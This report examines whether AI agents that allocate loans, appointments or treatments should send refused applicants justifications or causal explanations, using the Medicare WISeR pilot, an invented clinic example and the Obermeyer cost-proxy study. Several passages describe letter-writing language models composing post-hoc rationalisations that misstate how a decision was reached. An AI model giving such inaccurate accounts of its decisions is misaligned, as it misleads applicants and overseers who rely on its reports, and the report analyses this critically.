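# Should AI agents that allocate scarce resources give justifications or causal explanations?

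## What justifications and causal explanations are

Banks, public agencies and health systems use AI agents to help decide who gets scarce resources, such as a loan, a place on a training scheme or an appointment this week. An AI agent is software that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. It can read an application, use other programs, decide the outcome and draft the letter to the applicant. Many of those letters are refusals, and refused applicants usually want to know why. An office can answer them in two quite different ways.

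A justification gives the considerations that make a decision right or acceptable, such as that other patients were sicker or that the applicant's income was above the legal limit. A causal explanation gives the inputs, rules and steps that produced the decision. For example, the program multiplied values from the file by set weights and got a total below the cut-off. When an office applies a good rule correctly, one sentence can both justify and explain the decision, which is probably why people seldom separate the two in ordinary speech. But when the considerations that would defend a decision did not produce it, whoever designs the decision letter has to choose which account to give.

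AI researchers make roughly the same distinction, though *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) notes that the field has not settled on definitions. The paper quotes a survey article that treats a justification as an argument for the merits of a decision, which need not describe how the decision was made.

### Reasons that favour and reasons that move

The difference between justifications and causal explanations rests on an older distinction in the philosophy of action, between normative and motivating reasons. A normative reason is one that really counts in favour of a decision, whether or not the decider acted on it. A motivating reason is the one the decider acted on, whether good or bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), most if not all philosophers who now write on the topic accept this distinction.

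Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give an everyday case in which motivating and normative reasons diverge. John thinks he may have caught a disease that spreads through blood. He knows the transfusion service will test his blood and tell him if he has the disease, and he cannot be bothered to see his doctor, so he donates at a van visiting his university. His motivating reason is that he will get a test result. The normative reasons count against donating, since his doctor could settle the question just as well without putting other patients at risk. Suppose a colleague asks John why he gave blood, and he replies that hospitals are short of it. For most people that is a good reason to donate. It did not motivate John, and it is not a good enough reason in his case, because he suspects his blood is infected.

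Normative reasons also have weight. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to, and what one ought to do depends on which reason is weightier. So a justification has to do more than cite one true reason for the decision. If an office refuses an applicant by citing a real point against them but leaves out a weightier one in their favour, it has given a normative reason for the refusal but has not justified it.

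Alvarez (2009), in *How many kinds of reasons?*, argues that justifying and explanatory reasons differ in the role they play, not in whether they are facts or states of mind. Suppose a nurse tells Jess to fast because she is having an operation tomorrow. Jess then turns down a dinner invitation and tells her friend that she is fasting because she is having an operation tomorrow. The nurse used the fact to show what Jess ought to do, and Jess used it to explain what she was doing. The reasons given in refusal letters are ambiguous in the same way. An applicant who reads "others have waited longer than you" cannot tell from the words alone whether the office is defending its decision or reporting what its software did, and will naturally assume both.

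Alvarez adds a further role for reasons, which is to explain what a person did without having motivated it. If Angie missed a party because she forgot about it, her forgetting explains her absence, but it was not a consideration that led her to stay at home. Much of what happens inside a scoring program is similar. On an influential view, a person who acts for a reason must see that reason as counting in favour of the act, and we need not suppose that a weighted sum does this. For AI systems, "operative factor" is therefore a safer term than "motivating reason". An operative factor is an input or rule that made a difference to what the system decided. A causal explanation of an automated refusal cites operative factors, while a justification cites normative reasons.

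Writers on AI use the terms "justification" and "explanation" differently. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, contrast "descriptive" explanations of how an outcome arose with "normative" explanations of why it is right, which they also call justifications. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, also writes of "normative explanation", but he includes the agent's actual motives, so a confession of a bad motive would count. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, uses terms from the philosophy of science, placing the internal logic of a credit-scoring system in the "context of discovery" and the legal and social grounds for its result in the "context of justification". In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), "justification"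 means only the defence of using a model at all, across everyone it might affect, not the defence of a single decision. In this report, the word can refer to either defence, as long as it is clear which.

### What an allocating agent does

The agent first turns a referral letter, form or bank statement into values that a program can use, such as a date, an income or a level of urgency. If it misreads a referral date, every later step may run correctly and still give the wrong result.

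Next the agent calls a scoring model or applies a policy to those values. Kolářová and Schmude, drawing on work by Barocas and colleagues, distinguish systems by where the decision rule comes from. Some systems, such as software that checks welfare eligibility, apply rules that people already wrote. Others, such as automated grading, learn to predict the decisions that people made in the past. A third kind, such as predictive policing, derives a rule from data to meet a target that somebody chose. The source of the rule affects which account is easy to give. An office that coded its own rule can give a large part of the causal explanation by quoting it. If a program derived the rule to meet a target, the office can defend the target at length even if it knows little about the pattern the program found.

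If supply is fixed, the agent then ranks the applicants and goes down the list until the supply runs out. Each person's outcome therefore also depends on other people's files, and a score that is high enough to get an appointment in a quiet week can be too low in a busy one.

The agent's last step is to produce the letter, either by filling in a template or by using a language model, a program that generates text. Either way, the part that writes the letter may not be the part that made the decision, and what it can accurately report depends on what the designers pass to it. If it receives the scores and weights, it can list the operative factors. If it receives only the word "refused" and the office's published policy, it will write a fluent paragraph connecting the two, because that is its task. The result is a post-hoc rationalisation, a reason composed after the decision that may have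 played no part in it. This can also happen when one language model both decides and writes, since the reasons such models state do not always match what drove their answers.

### Where such systems are in use

Systems with some or all of these parts already help allocate benefits, credit and appointments. Austria's public employment service planned to use a program to rate jobseekers' employability so that counsellors could decide what support each one got. The plan stopped in 2020, but Kolářová and Schmude note that comparable systems remain in use elsewhere in Europe. Lenders score credit applicants using past borrowing and projected cash flows, though Górski observes that many still favour models simple enough for their own staff to handle. Some clinics predict which patients will miss an appointment and double-book their slots. Since January 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurance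 programme mainly for older people, has had private companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments in six states.

In the Medicare pilot, called WISeR, software, a clinician, a letter template and a separate contractor can all contribute to one refusal. The pilot introduced prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before treatment, for services that officials consider prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the steps. A company receives the doctor's request and uses "enhanced technology" and clinicians to compare it with Medicare's coverage criteria. Before the company refuses a request for failing those criteria, a clinician must review it and confirm that it fails them. The company then sends a letter based on a template that CMS has supplied or approved.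 If the doctor goes ahead anyway and bills Medicare, a separate contractor denies the claim, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

CMS requires each refusal letter to contain a "detailed explanation for the decision". Its list of required contents does not specify whether the letter must state the coverage criterion that the request failed, which would be part of a justification, or describe how the software and reviewer reached their decision, which would be a causal explanation.

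In the first months, some applicants received neither a justification nor a causal explanation. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports on the agency's warning letters to its contractors. In early February, 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some of them for 23 days, though the limit was three. The Arizona company had sent no letters. In Washington state, doctors complained that letters arrived blank or incomplete. The Arizona company replied that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. If so, the system was deciding cases without producing the letters.

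The companies earn a share of the spending that Medicare avoids, whereas the usual contractors recover the cost of their reviews, according to GAO. A letter might correctly state that a request failed the coverage criteria, which would be a normative reason for refusing it. But the letter cannot show whether the fee was also a motivating reason for the company. Hanson notes some checks on this incentive, since a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and poor quality scores reduce its pay. The warning letters do not show that anyone lost necessary care because of the early failures.

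Federal officials defend the pilot by arguing that prior authorisation can reduce fraud and contain costs. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients complain of a "horrendous" process full of red tape. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records. The first batch, about 1,000 pages, contained reports of patient harm and widespread delays and denials (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*). *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) released over 800 more pages in October.

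The best data so far compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country over the pilot's first six months. Brown University School of Public Health reported in *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) that patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer steroid injections than trends elsewhere would predict, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap narrowed after the first three months. This is decent evidence that the pilot caused a fall in treatment, but there is no evidence yet on whether the fall was justified. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said the team could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

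Medicare is an imperfect model for scarcity in one respect. The companies test each request against criteria, so no patient loses an injection because someone else ranked higher. In many allocations people do lose out that way, which a small invented case shows more clearly.

### A clinic with three appointments

A clinic has three appointments this week and five patients who need one. Its agent scores each patient from 0 to 10 on how urgent their need is, how long they have waited and how likely they are to attend. It multiplies these scores by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, adds them and gives the appointments to the three patients with the highest totals.

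| Patient | Urgency (× 0.6) | Waiting time (× 0.3) | Predicted attendance (× 0.1) | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 8 | 7.4 | Appointment |
| B | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7.5 | Appointment |
| C | 7 | 5 | 9 | 6.6 | Appointment |
| D | 7 | 6 | 3 | 6.3 | Refused |
| E | 4 | 9 | 7 | 5.8 | Refused |

D misses out by 0.3 of a point, and the clinic has to write. Here is one letter it could send:

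> We are sorry we cannot offer you an appointment this week. Our system scores patients on urgency, waiting time and how likely they are to attend. It predicted that you were unlikely to attend, which lowered your score.

And here is another:

> We are sorry that we cannot offer you an appointment this week. We give appointments first to the patients with the most urgent needs, and then to those who have waited longest. This week's appointments went to patients who ranked ahead of you on that basis.

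The first letter is a true causal explanation. C and D are equally urgent. D gained 0.3 of a point over C for waiting longer, but C gained 0.6 over D for a better attendance prediction, so C scored higher. If D's attendance prediction had been 7 instead of 3, D would have scored 6.7 and taken C's place.

This account is also selective, as any short one must be. Alvarez remarks that if her tulips die in April, she can correctly blame the cold spring or her own failure to bring them indoors, depending on what the questioner already knows. The clinic could just as truthfully have told D that it had only three appointments, or that a manager once decided that attendance should count. The clinic might be able to defend that decision, since an empty slot helps nobody, but the letter gives D only an unflattering forecast and no argument for using it.

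Most people would rather receive the second letter. It gives need and waiting time as reasons for seeing a doctor first, which few would dispute, and it does not hint that D is unreliable. But under the clinic's stated rule, the three appointments should have gone to A, B and D, with D ahead of C. A comes first in the table, with an urgency of 9. B, C and D tie on 7, so waiting time separates them: B has 8, D has 6 and C has 5.

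The second letter is therefore false as a causal explanation, because the agent never applied that rule. It also fails as a justification, because the considerations it cites favour giving D the appointment. D may know how urgent their own problem is and how long they have waited, but they can't spot the mistake without seeing C's row.

Suppose the clinic sends the same letter to E, who has waited longest but is the least urgent of the five and would come last under both the stated rule and the weighted score. For E, the letter gives a real normative reason for the refusal, even though the agent used a different rule. A program that writes letters using only a list of outcomes and the clinic's policy would send D and E the same letter, although the reason it gives is correct only for E.

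## The case for giving justifications

In its first letter, the clinic told patient D what had lowered their score, but not why attendance should count. Several philosophers and legal scholars think that refused applicants are owed reasons why the decision is right, and that explaining how it was computed adds little to those reasons.

The most developed version of this view began in medical ethics. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argued that a treatment decision is justifiable to a patient only if it fits the patient's values and the patient can see that it does. In 2026 Muralidharan and Savulescu extended the argument to other people affected by algorithms, such as loan applicants. They conclude that every good reason for wanting transparency, meaning that people can inspect an algorithm's inner workings, is really a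 reason for wanting justification. On their view, an algorithm that comes with good justifications doesn't also need to be transparent.

### From correct decisions to justified ones

Muralidharan and Savulescu start from the idea that a decision is correct if it meets the standards that apply in its setting. They call the facts that make it meet those standards its "correct-making features". For a medical treatment, these might be that it suits the patient's priorities, that the evidence supports the expected result, and that it leaves a fair share of care for other patients. The standards need not be moral. In a shipyard, container weights and the sailing schedule can make one way of stacking the containers correct.

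To understand why a decision is correct, people must grasp at least some of these features. Knowing that the decision-maker has a good track record is not enough. If a parole board keeps a prisoner in jail because a very reliable psychiatrist predicts that she will reoffend, she and her family will still want to know how it could be true that she is dangerous. How much people need to grasp varies. A patient can take a doctor's word for what a drug does, but has to see for herself how the treatment fits her life.

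Algorithms mostly use proxies, which are measured quantities that tend to correlate with the correct-making features, and rarely use those features themselves. Inspecting an algorithm therefore shows which proxies it used and how it combined them, but the reader still has to work out what the proxies stand for and whether those are the things that should matter.

Muralidharan and Savulescu illustrate this with Dave, who has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would probably cause mouth ulcers and take away his appetite. Dave comes from a culture centred on food and sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy it with his community. His doctor, Susan, has overlooked this and so leans towards chemotherapy. The software recommends palliative care, which suits Dave better. One of the factors that led to this recommendation is his ethnic group. If Dave learned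 only about that factor, he might well reject the right treatment. If he and Susan heard the argument about food, she would see her mistake and he would see why palliative care suits him.

The example shows that a true causal explanation can mislead, but it is a less reliable guide to decisions about scarce resources. Dave is choosing a treatment for himself, so his own values largely determine which choice is correct. When people compete for a resource, the features that make a decision correct include facts about the other applicants, which a refused applicant usually cannot check.

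### One system to decide and another to argue

Muralidharan and Savulescu propose using two models. An opaque model recommends a decision, and a separate model, trained on the relevant subject and on moral philosophy, writes an argument for the recommendation. A doctor or loan officer reads the argument and then accepts or rejects the recommendation. The argument is openly a post-hoc rationalisation. Whether it is honest to give applicants such reasons is a separate question from whether the reasons help anyone judge the decision.

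Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that the second model's reasons can justify following it over a more accurate model. Suppose system A is right 99% of the time and gives no reasons, while system B is right 80% of the time and gives reasons. One objection is that B adds nothing, because we should follow A whenever they disagree. They reply that it depends on B's reasons, which may show that this is one of the 1% of cases A gets wrong.

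If there are only two possible answers and the systems make their mistakes independently, A is right and B wrong in 19.8% of cases (0.99 × 0.20), and the reverse happens in 0.8% (0.01 × 0.80). So when they disagree, A is right about 96% of the time. To make B's answer the more likely one, B's argument would have to be of a kind that appears about 25 times as often when B is right as when B is wrong. Evidence that A had used another patient's file could easily meet that test, but a well-written paragraph about fair priorities could not, because a language model can write one for either answer. The reply therefore applies to reasons that someone can check.

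A second objection is that people fall for bad arguments. The second model will produce a case for every recommendation, including the wrong ones, and some of those cases will be persuasive. Muralidharan and Savulescu accept this risk but say that a genuine justification still has force. They add that designers can also make the first model reliable, so that there are fewer wrong decisions to defend. They also argue that people are better at finding mistakes in someone else's reasoning than at producing sound reasoning of their own, which is why journals use peer review. An argument for a wrong decision must contain some error of fact or logic, which an expert reader could find.

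This is a fair answer when the reader is a loan officer with the file open, but it is much weaker for the person who gets the letter. D can't detect the mistake in the clinic's second letter without C's scores, however well D can judge an argument. Applicants get this protection only if someone who can see all the files checks the letters.

### Fairness, planning, challenge and trust

People usually want transparency as a means to other goals, and Muralidharan and Savulescu consider four of these in turn. To examine fairness, they imagine a bank that rejects Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680. The second model's stated reason is that his score is below 720, but the bank generally rejects similar white applicants only when their scores fall to about 660. Either cut-off would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so a loan officer who sees one file at a time has no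 reason to object.

Muralidharan and Savulescu agree that the bank treats Sam unfairly, but they think the remedy is to audit the justifications and check that they are consistent with one another. They argue that looking inside the model would not settle whether it is fair, because in a society with a history of racial injustice, race or a proxy for it, such as an address, will help predict repayment even in a model that is equally accurate for every group. They consider such a model procedurally fair, though they accept that its results may be unjust.

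This kind of audit would catch Sam's bank, because the bank cites credit scores each time and the cut-offs conflict, but it might miss a subtler system. If the file holds 30 facts about each applicant, the second model could give a short credit history as the reason in one letter and an irregular income in the next, and never contradict itself. To find the bias, auditors would have to compare the outcomes of similar applicants. They could do that without examining the model's internals, which supports part of the argument, but consistent justifications do not prove that the bank is fair.

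In another of Muralidharan and Savulescu's examples, a loan officer refuses everyone with a score below 700, including Shyam, an Indian applicant with 680. Unknown to her, the software uses a cut-off of 710 for Indian applicants, but none of them happens to score between 700 and 710. They say the procedure is fair because her decisions and reasons would be the same without the software. If an Indian applicant with 705 applied, she would notice that the software's recommendation to refuse did not fit her standard, and she would approve the loan. An agent that decides alone and sends its own letters would refuse that applicant. Their argument covers only systems whose recommendations a person can reject, which excludes many allocating agents.

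The same limit affects planning, and of the four goals, this is the one where the argument applies least well to agents that act alone. Transparency is supposed to help people avoid a refusal next time, but Muralidharan and Savulescu point out that an operative factor may be something like race, which Sam cannot change. It is easier for him to meet reasonable standards, such as a decent credit score and a steady job. They admit that a justification may be a poor guide to getting a different result from the software, but think this hardly matters if the loan officer makes the real decision. At the clinic, the software makes the decision, so a letter about urgency and waiting time would encourage D to wait, when a better attendance prediction would have got D the appointment.

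They argue that an applicant can rightly challenge a decision only if it fails to meet the proper standards, regardless of how the software reached it. On this view, Dave has nothing to contest, because palliative care is right for him even if his ethnicity affected the recommendation. This seems correct about what makes a decision wrong, but people also need a way to find out when one is wrong. An agent that misreads a referral date may still refuse the right person by luck, but the misreading is good evidence that someone should review the case.

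Their argument about trust is more persuasive. On some accounts, only a moral agent can be trustworthy, so making software transparent cannot make it trustworthy. On others, trustworthiness is just reliability, and being able to inspect a model does not make it more reliable. But giving reasons can make the whole process more reliable, because an expert who spots a bad argument can overrule the software. Reasons also help the expert take responsibility, which makes people more willing to trust them. Most people would trust a mechanic who refunds failed repairs over an equally good one who doesn't, and a doctor who understands why a recommendation is sound is better placed to take responsibility for it. However, this argument only supports trust in the doctor, so it gives no reason to trust an agent that acts without one.

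### Kidneys, painkillers and appeal courts

Babic and colleagues, including Savulescu, reach a similar conclusion using the example of Tom, who asks why an algorithm has placed him low in the queue for a kidney. A common technical answer comes from LIME, which builds a simple model to imitate the complex one for cases close to Tom's and then reports the simple model's weights. Babic and colleagues compare this to drawing a straight line that touches a curve at one point, where it fits, but drifts away elsewhere. Tom would receive the weights of a model that nobody used to rank him, and no argument for his place in the queue.

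They say a proper answer would compare Tom with the other patients on how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, whether he could cope with major surgery and perhaps how many good years he would gain. It might also respect fixed limits, such as never counting race. As an example of an unjustified result, they imagine a queue of 100 people. The first 50 are white, in their fifties and in poor health. The other 50, including Tom at number 57, are Black, in their twenties and in good health. It is hard to think of a defence of this order based on its outcome.

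If a coin flip had set the order of the queue, one could argue that the process made it fair, however it turned out. Babic and colleagues doubt that a lottery is the right way to allocate organs in normal times, though they think it might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency. They do not say whether justifications in general should rest on processes or outcomes. The choice affects what Tom should be told. A justification that appeals to a fair procedure has to include a true account of that procedure, because a lottery can justify Tom's place only if one was really held.

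Babic and colleagues also argue that people can reasonably trust what they do not understand. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades, although researchers still do not fully know how it works. People trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* makes the same point with aspirin and statins, and *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* advises regulators that if nobody can explain an AI tool, they may judge it by its justifiability.

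The comparison works better for predictions than for allocations. A trial can show that paracetamol relieves pain because everyone agrees on what the drug is for, but no trial can show who should get the last kidney until somebody has decided what a good allocation would be. The drug example also supports relying on a track record more than giving reasons in individual cases, and defenders of the reliable but silent system A were relying on its track record.

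Babic and colleagues argue that understanding a system is not enough to make people trust it. Their example is a simple organ-allocation rule that anyone can read. It weighs all the accepted factors properly, but it also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Nobody would trust the rule more after reading it, but people would distrust it because they had found out about the car. If a second model wrote arguments for each ranking, those arguments need not mention the car. Babic and colleagues concede in a note that understanding a system can be enough to make someone distrust it, which is a considerable benefit when the system is bad.

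Their legal analogy concerns appeals in the US federal courts. An appeal judge normally accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. The appeal judge may suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor favours the police, but still reviews the written opinion and not the motives behind it. Evidence of a bribe would be an exception. The analogy shows that a mature institution can hold people to account mainly through their stated reasons. But appeal judges can test those reasons against the evidence in the trial record, while a refused applicant normally has only the letter.

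Babic and colleagues argue that the claim to a justification is strongest for sensitive decisions about scarce goods, such as medical care or government contracts. They do not think every automated decision needs one, and requiring one for each prediction of a share-trading program would make no sense. In intermediate cases, people might get a justification if they apply for one. They defend the duty to justify decisions because it exposes the decision-maker to criticism, gives society a chance to stop and think, and shows respect for someone who may have to go without. They reject justifications that serve only to placate people.

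### A hospital algorithm that predicted costs

The best evidence for this argument comes from a real allocation, which also shows the argument's limits. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Places were scarce because the extra care included dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The system automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment and prompted doctors to consider those above the 55th.

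Black patients with a score at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, while white patients with the same score had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The program predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year as a proxy for their need for care. It did not use race as an input, and its predictions were accurate. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because of barriers to care and worse relationships with doctors. An accurate forecast of spending therefore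 understated how ill Black patients were.

Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that knowing everything about the cost prediction would not settle whether the allocation was right. The allocation was wrong if places should go to the patients with the greatest need. But cost might be a good proxy if places should go to those who would benefit most, and people who use less care would also gain less from the programme. This second possibility looks doubtful here, since the health systems assumed that the neediest patients would benefit most. Even so, nobody can tell from the figures that the allocation was wrong without first deciding what it was supposed to achieve.

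Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the hospital's data to see how much the choice of target mattered. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% Black when it predicted chronic conditions. They note of the possible targets that "any could be justified as a measure of patients' likely benefit". That supports requiring a justification for the target, but it is also a reason to be wary of accepting the first plausible one. Someone could have sensibly defended the cost model, for example, since one aim of the programme was to save money.

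The researchers could find the gap without looking inside the program, by comparing scores with health records. To trace the gap to the cost target, they needed the program's inputs and objective. The case therefore supports Muralidharan and Savulescu on what it takes to judge an allocation, but not their claim that justification makes transparency unnecessary, because fixing the scores required knowing how they arose.

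The hospital's enrolment figures also give a reason not to assume that a professional involved in the decision will notice what the software missed. Doctors saw information from patients' records before deciding whom to enrol, yet 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black, barely more than the 18.3% that random choice among patients with similar scores would have produced. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score level would have given 26.9%. Written arguments of the kind that Muralidharan and Savulescu propose might have helped, but the doctors did not have them.

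A list of inputs also reveals little about whether a decision is right because a model can use accurate information in a way that misleads. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show mathematically that adding information can make a model better at predicting a proxy, such as arrests, but worse at predicting the outcome that matters, such as crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where the police patrol heavily. That person will probably be arrested more often in future. Yet if neighbourhood has little effect on crime itself, they have probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there. A feature attribution could correctly show that the neighbourhood raised their risk score, but recognising that it should not have would take a theory of how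 arrests come about.

### What a justification should contain

Górski supports the distinction between discovery and justification by comparing lenders with courts. People expect a judge to give the facts, the law and an argument connecting them, not to describe which neurons fired or how their mind wandered during the case. Górski thinks a lender should likewise give a refused borrower the facts of the application, the relevant legal and contractual terms, and the reasoning that leads from these to the refusal. A statement that being 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection provides none of that. In earlier research by Górski and others, lawyers who saw the output of explanation tools were unsure how to interpret it.

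Górski also compares a credit-scoring agency to an expert witness. A Polish court may consult an expert but does not have to follow the expert's opinion, and its judgment cannot just say that the expert decided. Similarly, a bank should not be able to justify a decision just by citing an outside score. This is a good argument against letters that say only that the score was too low. It does not show that the bank can ignore how the agency calculated the score, since a court that relied on an expert would want to know that the expert's method was sound.

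Kolářová and Schmude want a broader kind of justification that sets out the norms and values behind a whole system. They distinguish this from text that rationalises single decisions. They argue that people tend to treat automated systems as if they had purposes, and so ask what an institution is trying to achieve and whether that is right. The answers help applicants decide whether to accept or contest a refusal, and having to write them makes institutions think about accountability from the start.

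Kolářová and Schmude propose that justifications should state values, present more than one side, invite disagreement and suit the relationship between the institution and the reader. They sketch two examples for the abandoned Austrian jobseeker program. One gives arguments for and against the claim that misclassification could harm people, and the other lists the ethical principles that guided the system. Both would give a jobseeker claims to dispute, though a list of principles cannot show whether the program followed them. Kolářová and Schmude have not tested the designs on jobseekers.

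Supporters of justifications disagree about who should write them. Muralidharan and Savulescu would have a second model write them. Górski thinks language models could draft them from the case file, supported by a layer of logical rules because such models invent facts. Babic and colleagues argue that justifications should generally not be automated, because software can collect facts but facts alone cannot settle which values should come first.

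These views can be combined if people choose and defend the standard and software applies it to each file. At the clinic, a manager would have to say why attendance should count and why it gets a weight of 0.1. The program would then report how D and the other patients scored under that rule. A letter containing both would be a justification, but it would also disclose much of how the decision was made. Kolářová and Schmude think applicants need both justifications and causal explanations, because justifications without evidence from explanations "can be tuned to satisfy their reader" while the system discriminates.

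## The case for disclosing how the decision was made

The clinic's second letter gave D respectable reasons for the refusal, but its agent had reached the decision in another way, and D had no way to know that. Several philosophers think offices should therefore disclose how they decide, even when they can also defend the result. They disagree about what people lose without this disclosure: the means to speak up for themselves, a check on the powerful, proof that somebody considered their case, or the knowledge they need to plan their lives.

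### Speaking up for oneself

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a scoring model called IMPACT to help decide which teachers to fire. The model was complex, its developer kept the details private, and teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the dismissals. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) uses cases like this to argue that people have a right to explanations from powerful institutions they can't realistically avoid.

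Vredenburgh adopts a theory on which a right limits what decision-makers may do. A right must protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, and do so better than the alternatives without imposing too great a burden. The right to explanation protects an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules, act so as to meet them, and hold officials to account for mistakes or unfairness. Opaque algorithms and opaque bureaucracies both threaten this interest, and the right applies to both.

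Vredenburgh thinks people need both normative and causal explanations. To comment on a rule or challenge a decision, they need to know the rule and the main reasons for adopting it or applying it to them, which is a modest justification. To act, they need to know the rule and what generally causes the result it rewards. If a lender favours people who are likely to repay, applicants should learn what helps people repay. This causal explanation is about borrowers in general, not the history of one refusal. At the clinic, D would learn that attendance counts and what helps patients keep appointments, but not that the agent had given D a 3.

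Vredenburgh defends leaving out how each person's case was processed, citing Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that sent people automated demands to repay benefits. The program averaged each person's annual income across every fortnight of the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to earn A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they had no work and rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without finding out exactly how the program had handled their file.

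That worked because people knew what they had earned and when. If the clinic's agent misreads D's referral date, publishing the scoring rule won't reveal the mistake, because D also needs to see the date the agent used.

Vredenburgh would also let offices keep costs down by describing a complex process with simpler rules that are only approximately true. This is risky for people near a cut-off. The rule "urgency first, then waiting time" correctly predicts the outcomes for three of the clinic's five patients, but not for C and D, who were competing for the last appointment.

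Vredenburgh recognises that a simplified account can create an illusion of understanding, and proposes giving people free help from experts to use what they learn. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, applicants received refusals for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to ask which signature or document was missing. For high-stakes decisions about harms or entitlements, Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply. For other benefits, she thinks it may be enough that the people competing for them are equally well informed.

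### Deciding rightly for the right reasons

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2024) starts from the power that software gives some people over others. Those who use software to govern must answer for what they decide, how they decide it and who authorised them. Justifying a decision covers only what they decided. A wise and kind dictator might be able to justify every decree, but people would still have good reason to object to the dictatorship.

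Lazar also argues that authority must be visible. He imagines a town that secretly uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables and keeps no record of their names. When one of them orders a resident to pick up litter, the resident can't tell whether the order is official. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority. Similarly, people must be able to find out whether those who govern them are using their power properly, which requires knowing how decisions are made.

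Using power properly includes making the right decision for the right reasons. The clinic's refusal of E was correct under its published rule, but only by luck, because the agent used a different rule. Lazar wants explanations to show whether a small change in the data would have reversed the decision, and whether an engineer chose arbitrarily between equally accurate models that would have led to different decisions about this person. He also wants to know when a system has relied on a correlation even though the cause matters. For instance, an attendance forecast may not distinguish a careless patient from one whose bus no longer runs.

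To hold anyone accountable, the public also needs to know who contributed to the result. If the clinic says only that its system ranked D fourth, it leaves out the manager who made attendance count and the company that built the forecast. Lazar wants an audit trail that runs from the decision, through the people who made it, to a democratic source of authority. In the Medicare pilot, that trail would include a company that earns a share of the spending it prevents. Patients could not learn this from even a perfect statement of the coverage criteria.

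*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) argues that an official who acts on a system's recommendation needs an explanation of that recommendation to be responsible for the decision.

Lazar does not think any of this requires a technical account of a model's internals. An institution can say what rules and evidence it used, who was in charge and whether it treated similar cases alike. He uses the same point to answer the objection that people often rationalise their own decisions. A court or agency can document its procedure without knowing what went on in anyone's head.

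The argument supports explaining decisions to the public more than to refused applicants. Lazar thinks that the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, whose representatives could receive them in private if publication would help people game the system. He also accepts that a person refused on good grounds may have no valid complaint, even if the process was improper. E might therefore have no claim to a personal explanation, although the public should know that the clinic is not following its own rule.

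### Giving the case proper consideration

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, argue that people who make high-stakes decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or parole, have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about. Some of these duties are epistemic (concerning knowledge and belief) and others are practical. Automated decision-making sometimes violates them, which Grant and colleagues think counts heavily against using opaque systems.

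This would help explain why people complain that nobody looked at their case, even when the decision was correct. Suppose a clerk refuses E without opening the file. Someone else could later write an accurate justification, but the clerk would still have failed to consider E. The clerk seems to have had an epistemic duty to find out the relevant facts and a practical duty to let them affect the decision. An office that relies on an opaque system may not know whether it has fulfilled either duty.

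A causal account is useful here mainly as evidence of whether anyone considered the applicant. A justification written by working back from the outcome can read the same either way, while a record of the inputs and steps can reveal that an important fact played no part. But disclosure does not itself fulfil the duty to consider applicants. A clinic could publish every detail of a formula that ignores urgency and still fail to consider its patients.

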